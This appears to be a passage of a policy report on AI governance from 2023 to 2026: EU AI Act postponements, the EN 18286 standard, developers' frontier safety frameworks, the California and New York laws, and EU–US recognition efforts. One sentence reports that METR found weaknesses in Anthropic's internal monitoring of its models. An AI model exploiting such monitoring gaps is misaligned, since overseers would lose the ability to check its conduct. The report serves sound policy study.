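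Instead, the EU postponed the high-risk duties. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital laws, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. For AI, this led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026. It took effect at the end of that month, days before the duties would have begun.

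| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under other EU safety laws | An AI system in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation lists late standards among the reasons for the change, along with late guidance and the failure of member states to set up their authorities in time. Companies would have had to comply without an agreed way to show that they did, and national authorities might have interpreted the same general wording differently.

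The delay harms the people the Act was meant to protect. An applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's safeguards on data, testing or human oversight, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. For some products, the delay also lasts longer than the table suggests. A developer that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling that tool after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company with a product nearly ready therefore has a reason to launch it before the deadline.

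In 2004 the Commission refused to postpone the accounting standard IAS 39. That standard was finished, and the Commission could remove the passages it disliked, whereas most of the AI standards did not yet exist in 2026. When a law depends on a private committee for its details, the committee's timetable can determine when the law applies.

### EN 18286

In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for the AI Act. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The standard supports only Article 17 of the Act, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced that it "changes everything".

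That article lists 13 subjects on which a provider needs written policies and procedures, including design, testing, data management, record-keeping, the reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers. EN 18286 turns this list into requirements covering a product from the first idea to its use by customers. The draft sent out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), had separate clauses on verifying the system, controlling suppliers, handling later changes and monitoring the system after sale. Unusually, it defined quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers.

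Annex ZA of EN 18286 is one of the two annexes that matter most to a company that wants to know what the standard will do for it. It matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they support, and so shows how far the presumption of conformity extends. The presumption covers the quality management system but not the requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 9 to 15, although some of the subjects overlap. For instance, Article 17 requires a company to have a risk management system, and Article 9 determines what that system must do. A company that follows the standard can presume that it has the necessary procedures, but not that its hiring software is accurate, secure or built on suitable data.

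The other is Annex C, which was Annex D in the draft. It is a crosswalk between EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, so it helps a company find work it can reuse but does not extend the presumption of conformity to a 42001 certificate.

### A company that already has a 42001 certificate

If a hiring-software developer obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025 and wants to sell in the EU after December 2027, it can extend its existing management system instead of building a new one.

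| Subject | What the company already has | What it must add for Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The part of the business it chose to include | Every high-risk system it provides |
| Responsibilities and records | Named roles, trained staff, controlled documents and regular reviews by managers | Little, except that the roles must cover all 13 subjects |
| Legal compliance | A general review of the laws that affect it | A written strategy for meeting each requirement of the Act, including after changes to the system |
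| Risk | Its own criteria and an assessment of effects on people | A process for reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to the level the Act requires |
| Testing | Records of its tests and its own criteria for using them | Procedures for tests before, during and after development, and a schedule for them |
| After the sale | Some monitoring, and perhaps a plan for telling users about faults | A monitoring system for each product, and reports of serious incidents to the authorities |

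The company probably saves the most work on the rows for responsibilities and records, because training staff and getting them to keep records takes time in any organisation. It saves much less on the rows for risk and legal compliance. It must cover every subject that Article 17 lists, even if it has left out some of ISO/IEC 42001's controls.

Suppose the company learns in January 2028 that its software is marking down applicants who have taken career breaks. Its existing procedures require it to log the fault, estimate the consequences and choose a response using its own criteria. Under the AI Act, it must also decide whether the fault is a serious incident. Unlawful discrimination can be one, because the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If it is, the company must report it within 15 days and correct the software. A company that followed only its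 42001 procedures could miss that deadline.

After extending its management system, the company still has to show that the software meets Articles 9 to 15. Until the Commission cites standards for those articles, the company must work out its own methods and defend them if an authority objects.

The Act lets providers of hiring software assess themselves, without an outside auditor. A company that follows EN 18286 and declares this can therefore gain a presumption of conformity, which an audited 42001 certificate does not provide. EN 18286 is closer to what the Act requires, but outsiders may do less to check that a company follows it. In accounting, investors gained most where countries tightened enforcement. If that applies here, the benefits of EN 18286 will depend largely on whether national authorities inspect these companies after December 2027.

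The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized providers meet certain parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, provided they are not tied to larger businesses. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts can be simplified. It must also preserve the level of protection, which will limit how much it can simplify.

### The standards still to come

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) listed the other main standards in April 2026, when all of them were drafts. EN 18286 was the first to be published.

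| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | International work it can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | |
| Quality of data, and bias | 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970, on logging |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, and ISO/IEC 4213, on classification |
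| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001, by way of the crosswalk |

"prEN" marks a draft European standard. The international texts in the last column mostly describe how to record or measure something. Agreement between Europe and the rest of the world looks easiest there, because two countries can count errors the same way and still disagree about how many are acceptable.

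The missing standards matter especially to manufacturers of regulated products. Some EU safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Suppose a toymaker adds an AI system that stops a toy car before it hits a child. It can use this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications, for all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 does not help, since it covers Article 17. Until the other standards are ready, the toymaker has to pay an approved assessor, known as a notified body, to check the product. (A foreign assessor qualifies only under an agreement with the EU.)

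The 2026 amendments add to the work by requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. These standards are supposed to build on the AI standards the Commission has already cited. The Commission must also write AI requirements into the law on machinery, because the EU has taken most machines out of the AI Act's direct scope. By August 2028, a maker of industrial robots and a maker of medical devices may therefore follow different texts on AI risk within the EU. The amendments call for consistent protection under both texts, but somebody will have to check whether the protection is consistent in practice.

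### Who can see the drafts

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and keep their working documents confidential. The public can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage but cannot read the minutes that record how it was developed. Participants also promise not to reveal, without consent, who said what in meetings or which organisation a speaker works for.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the Commission should make CEN and CENELEC publish the minutes and name the experts' employers and the clients of any consultants who took part. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read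 them.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. It said that until then the drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to them. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reading of the judgment is coherent, but it gives outsiders a right to the text only after the experts have made all the choices. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

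The Commission answered the charge of domination by industry by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. According to the results, more than half of the experts represented civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry, and the complainant wanted consultants to disclose such clients. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission itself had no official figures on the experts' employers. The number of experts from each group also does not show who wrote the important passages.

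The Commission had better evidence on access. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. The EU gives the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all European standards. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the draft standard, 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment through JTC 21. The Commission also reasonably said that the work needs people who know how companies build AI systems. CEN and CENELEC could still publish the minutes with all these arrangements in place.

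The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions.

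The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, not whether the drafting was balanced. People outside JTC 21 can't easily judge that balance while the drafters' employers and the minutes remain secret. The IASB, by contrast, discusses its standards in public meetings. When it changed IAS 39 under political pressure in October 2008, outsiders could see how the board voted and which objections its members raised. Someone who suspects that a company weakened a passage of EN 18286 has no comparable record to consult.

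### The plan for faster standards

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a law on standard-setting that would replace the 2012 regulation. According to KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, the Commission regards slow standards as one of the ten worst barriers in the single market (*Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*). Bonini (2026) reported in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* that the change was supposed to save €300 million a year.

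An EU proposal aims to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) lists the main measures. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. Companies could use interim results to help show that they comply, and organisations other than the three the EU recognises could contribute standards.

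The new four-year target would have been too slow for the AI Act. EN 18286 was published three years and two months after the Commission's first request, and it still came too late for the original deadline. If JTC 21 had taken the full four years, it would have finished in May 2027. The target would help with batteries or building materials, where the product is fairly stable. For AI, the use of interim results might matter more, since a company could have worked from the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 nine months before the final text came out, at the risk that the draft would change.

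Opening the system to other organisations could bring in existing technical work. But the JRC rejected many international texts because they had a different purpose, and a text from an industry group could have the same problem. The Commission would still need staff to check for this. For the AI standards, it chose to rely on its own experts instead of the outside consultants it often uses. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, wants a permanent team of in-house experts for all standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC also warned that faster procedures must not make the work less inclusive or transparent.

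The reaction to the proposal was favourable, though small companies were less sure that they would benefit. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported that the Commission had promised small companies more representation. Small Business Standards (SBS) and two other associations supported the proposal's aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, but called for a stronger role for small companies than the proposal gave them. A shorter timetable could make that role harder to achieve, because a company with five employees cannot easily spare one for more frequent meetings.

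## AI developers' safety frameworks and the laws built on them, 2023–2026

EN 18286 covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. For the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, lawmakers built on the frontier safety frameworks that the leading developers had already written for themselves. In 2025 the EU, California and New York adopted the outline of these frameworks but let each company choose most of its own limits.

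### How a framework works

A typical framework lists the dangers that concern the company and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. It also describes how the company tests for that ability, which safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold, and how managers decide whether to go ahead.

If a developer fears that its next model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, its staff test the model before release. They question it about laboratory work and compare beginners who use it with beginners who have only a search engine. The tests should reveal what a determined attacker could get from the model, so OpenAI, for example, tests a version that almost never refuses to answer. If the model is at or near the threshold, the developer adds filters that block dangerous answers. It also tightens security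 around the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. Managers then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

A company can release a model that has crossed a threshold if it has added enough safeguards. How much a framework constrains the company depends on how precisely it defines the threshold and what it requires the company to do if the safeguards are inadequate.

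### From one policy to twelve

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI issued its first version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in May 2024.

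Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. For the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had an internal group to recommend safeguards and a board committee that could delay a release.

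Four more companies joined later. The commitments had no penalty for missing the deadline. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

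METR compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
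| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and updates. Fewer include the elements an outsider would need to work out when a company has to stop. Counting the frameworks together also hides how much they differ. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination. The dangers that the twelve frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

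The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has promoted the same outline. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It published a brief on the components of a framework in 2024, then released a series of technical reports on thresholds, tests, safeguards and outside assessment in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists those reports among the work that informed it, along with the pages where Anthropic and OpenAI explain their own policies.

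### Three texts on biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for help with biological weapons. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The table gives Google DeepMind's threshold from the September 2025 version of its framework, which METR quotes, and its other rules from the April 2026 revision.

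| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios |
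| Compared with | No stated baseline | The tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Response | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as now | Do not release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Release if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Second threshold | A well-funded team could develop a new weapon without the rare specialist it would otherwise need | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could make one with laboratory tools and no human help | A lower level, added in 2026, for significant but less severe risks |
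| Response to the second threshold | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise governments | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Assess and reduce the risk in proportion to its size |

Suppose a model could teach biology graduates to produce a known agent but could not help them release it. The model would meet OpenAI's first threshold but probably not Anthropic's, which requires help with using the weapon as well as making it.

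Google DeepMind's wording does not specify whether severity is judged by the expected harm a model adds or by the harm an attack would cause. Suppose a group's chance of carrying out an attack that kills 5,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year without generative AI, and 3 in 10,000 with the model. The additional expected harm is 2/10,000 × 5,000, or one death a year, which is not severe on this scale, although an attack that kills 5,000 is.

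Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. If 10% of beginners complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20% with last year's model and 25% with the new one, the new model adds 15 percentage points to the 2021 figure but only five to last year's. If a developer always compared each model with the previous one, its models might never cross a threshold, however capable they became. OpenAI prevents this by fixing its baseline at 2021.

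The companies differ most in how they respond to the higher danger. OpenAI's text calls for a halt, while Anthropic plans to extend protections it already has. Anthropic recommends more for the industry, including security strong enough that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to steal the weights, which it puts at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. But it does not promise to reach that level on its own. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to "2+" in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, meaning level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

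None of the three texts gives a number for "significantly", "meaningful" or "acceptable". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is fair and also applies to the other two companies. In the companies' defence, the tests are new and change quickly, and a precise threshold that measured the wrong thing would give false confidence.

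### Promises that depend on rivals

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic explains that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may be less safe.

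The argument can be modeled as a game in which two developers each choose strict or weak safeguards. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both are strict and 1 if both are weak. If only one is strict, it gets 0 and its rival gets 2. Each developer therefore does better by matching its rival's choice. If the chance of a strict rival is p, strict safeguards yield 3p on average and weak ones yield 2p + (1 − p), so strict safeguards are better when p is above one half. These developers could agree on a common rule and still not follow it because neither trusts the other, whereas FASB and the IASB disagreed about which common rule to use.

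Anthropic's policy contains promises for this situation. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay its own work until it matches them. It will also delay if it is clearly in the lead. But it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Such promises also fail if a developer has more to gain from weak safeguards when its rival is strict. If that payoff were 4 instead of 2, each developer would choose weak safeguards whatever the other did, and only an outside rule could make both strict.

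OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have converged on an exception for competition, with different conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind counts the weak safeguards of similar public models as a reason why its own release would add little risk. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison.

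OpenAI's halt rule first became relevant on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. At that threshold, the framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this finding and a separate security incident led the company to slow development. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met new security requirements, while others that already met them continued.

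On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards for release. The framework clearly affected what the company did, and the new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But OpenAI decided for itself when the threshold applied and which safeguards were enough to resume. It also announced that it would revise the framework, so the version it applied to Astra may not apply to Astra's successors.

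### How the pattern became law

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice explaining how. The code is voluntary, and some developers declined to sign all or part of it, but the Act's duties still apply to them. Signatories agree to write a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to the text that METR reproduces.

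California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds, but the law does not set any itself. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company does not follow its published framework.

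New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought the bill close to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same as California |
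| Harm | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | The same as California |
| Publication | Summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary; fuller versions go to the EU's AI Office | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar to California |
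| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | None required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

An operation is a single arithmetic step in training. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of weights by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but the model is well below California's threshold. TensorFeed, an AI news site, points out that California's heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so a young company could train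 a larger model than the one in this example and still not need a framework.

The rules differ on which incidents developers should report, as well as on deadlines. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet come to harm. Under the EU code, the theft counts as a serious security breach, which the developer should report within five days. In California, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it there.

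Anthropic's own policy is stricter on outside review than either state law in only one case. An outside reviewer must see almost all of a risk report and publish an opinion on it if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information a researcher would need to assess the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic decides whether a model has that ability, but its trust can request a review in other cases. METR has reviewed parts of several Anthropic reports, and in March 2026 it described several new weaknesses that a staff member had found in the company's internal monitoring.

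At the federal level, by contrast, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it uses the same thresholds as the state laws, or any at all.

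### One company, two definitions of catastrophe

Developers now often keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both SB 53 and the EU code. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still uses, defines "severe harm" much more narrowly, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

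OpenAI's legal document counts a smaller amount of harm than its Preparedness Framework does, which makes it look much stricter. But its two upper tiers for biological weapons repeat the framework's two thresholds almost word for word, so OpenAI did not lower the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Whether the two documents seem far apart or matched therefore depends on whether a reader compares their definitions of harm or their biological thresholds.

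The law did change which risks OpenAI covers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described this as no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. The EU code requires signatories to always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's legal document includes it. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and sets tiers only for the other three.

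Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate document. Its own policy uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, a far higher bar than SB 53's 50 casualties. The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the worst risks. The separate document may also limit its liability, since a developer that put its most ambitious goals into its SB 53 framework could be penalised for missing them.

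### How much has converged

California's and New York's laws have largely converged. They cover the same companies and define catastrophe the same way, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. The EU's rules have the same outline as the two states' laws but differ on which models they cover and which incidents developers must report.

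The company frameworks have converged less than their headings suggest. The state laws do little to bring them closer, because they require each company to have thresholds but don't require the thresholds to match. The IASC's early standards had a similar weakness, because they let two companies account for the same takeover in different ways. SB 53 at least makes each company's choices public, so outsiders can compare them.

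The existing agreement also comes from fewer independent sources than the number of documents suggests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its internal reports and says Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company also takes part in SC 42, the international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, and supports the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices work across companies and countries. This overlap makes it easier to agree on vocabulary and share what works, but five documents that repeat one company's idea are not five separate judgements that the idea is sound. Companies outside the group, including several Chinese developers, have had much less influence on these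 shared ideas.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements, common procedures for reporting incidents, and national and international standards that complement each other, and argued that the United States should lead. OpenAI had earlier proposed a federal law that would override state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, pointed out that the proposal specified the override far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds and the bodies that would assess companies. If Congress adopted the proposal in that form, it would free developers from differing state laws before anyone had agreed on a common limit to replace them.

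On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company wants developers to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Rival developers would then have to accept the same threshold and test, which the Seoul commitments did not require.

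## Recognition, trade disputes and arbitrage in AI rules, 2021–2026

A developer that follows California's safety law still has to comply with the EU's rules separately, because neither government accepts compliance with the other's rules in place of its own. In accounting, the SEC and the EU removed most of this kind of duplicate work in 2007 and 2008. For AI, governments have so far done little more than describe how they might recognize each other's rules.

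### What the law recognises

A notified body, or approved assessor, must check some products that contain high-risk AI. The European Commission's text of *Article 39* of the AI Act, as amended to July 2026, lets a foreign body do this work if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements for assessors or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. If Canada signed such an agreement and a Toronto laboratory won approval, the laboratory could certify an AI-controlled toy for sale in Germany, but it would test the toy against the AI Act rather than any Canadian AI rule.

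Article 39 therefore recognises foreign assessors, and through this their results, but not foreign rules. Recital 127 adds that the European Commission should "actively explore" ways to recognise results from abroad and pursue agreements with other countries. A recital explains a law's purpose and does not oblige anyone to reach a deal. No agreement seems to cover the AI Act yet.

Article 39 would also help only some developers, because providers of hiring software assess themselves and general-purpose models never go to a notified body. Where a notified body has a role, its duties depend on the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the assigned procedure affects the requirements assessors must meet. A foreign laboratory could therefore qualify to assess one kind of system and not another.

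The EU and the United States have had a mutual recognition agreement since 1998, but it covers six kinds of goods, such as telecoms equipment and medicines, and does not cover AI. It recognises test results, so an American laboratory can test a radio against EU rules and the EU will accept the certificate. Even this limited arrangement never worked as planned for electrical safety or medical devices. Such agreements also depend on politics. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update its agreement with Switzerland because of a wider dispute between them. Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market, although Swiss rules closely followed the EU's.

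The latest transatlantic attempt is the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which sets out the terms of a future trade agreement. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU and US Publish Joint Statement on Framework for Trade Negotiations* (2025), the two sides committed to mutual recognition of car standards and to easier conformity assessment in more industries. The German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* (2025) adds that American assessors may check the cybersecurity of goods bound for the EU, and that the two sides will negotiate a recognition agreement on cybersecurity. On AI, the explainer mentions an EU commitment to buy at least $40 billion of American chips. EU acceptance for cybersecurity does not qualify an American laboratory under Article 39.

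Two American state laws included narrower provisions. Colorado's 2024 act would have accepted an impact assessment done for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect, but the legislature replaced the act before it took effect. California's SB 53 lets a state agency designate a federal rule on incident reports that is at least as strict as the state's own, which developers could then follow instead. This is the only one of the AI provisions that recognises another government's rules, and it does not extend to reports under the EU's code.

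| Arrangement | What it recognises | Does it cover AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 39 of the AI Act | Assessors, and so their results | Yes, where a system needs an outside check and the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country |
| EU–US agreement of 1998 | Test results and certificates | No |
| EU–US framework of 2025 | Rules for cars; assessors for cybersecurity | No |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Impact assessments made for similar laws | It would have, but never took effect |
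| California's SB 53 | Federal rules on incident reports | Yes, once the state designates one |

### The roadmap of 2022

The EU and the United States tried to bring their approaches to AI closer together before the AI Act became law. In December 2022, their Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and officials, published the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, which called for three expert groups. One would agree on the meaning of terms such as "risk tolerance", another, on standards and tools, would build a public collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness, and the third would track new risks using incident reports.

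The plan did not provide for any form of recognition. Including a metric in the shared collection would not "constrain or prejudge" either side's regulation. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), a one-page record of a meeting with companies and other groups, states more directly that both sides kept full autonomy and that the council would not produce standards.

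The experts finished a shared vocabulary, the European Commission's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. Its second edition, released in April 2024, added 13 terms and revised 24, according to the Potomac Officers Club, an American network for government contractors. At that month's Trade and Technology Council meeting, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, agreed to exchange scientific information on benchmarks and risks, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The statement called the roadmap essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate", but its passage on AI did not announce the shared collection of metrics or the risk tracker.

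That was the council's last meeting. In March 2025, the Polish institute PISM noted in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* that at least one more should already have taken place, and said the new administration might simply ignore the council. By June 2026, ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* listed it among the transatlantic projects that had failed "after reams of meetings". ITIF is a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line on EU technology rules, but few people would dispute that the council has stopped working.

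A common vocabulary was a sensible start, since regulators cannot judge whether two rules are equivalent if they use "risk" differently. But the AI roadmap offered no reward for completing it, whereas the accounting roadmap of 2005 offered an end to the reconciliation requirement. No developer stood to gain market access if the AI experts finished their work, and no official had to explain a missed deadline to a waiting industry. Even the vocabulary has had a gap since September 2026, because American agencies now use "super intelligence" where the joint list has "artificial intelligence".

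### Trade disputes

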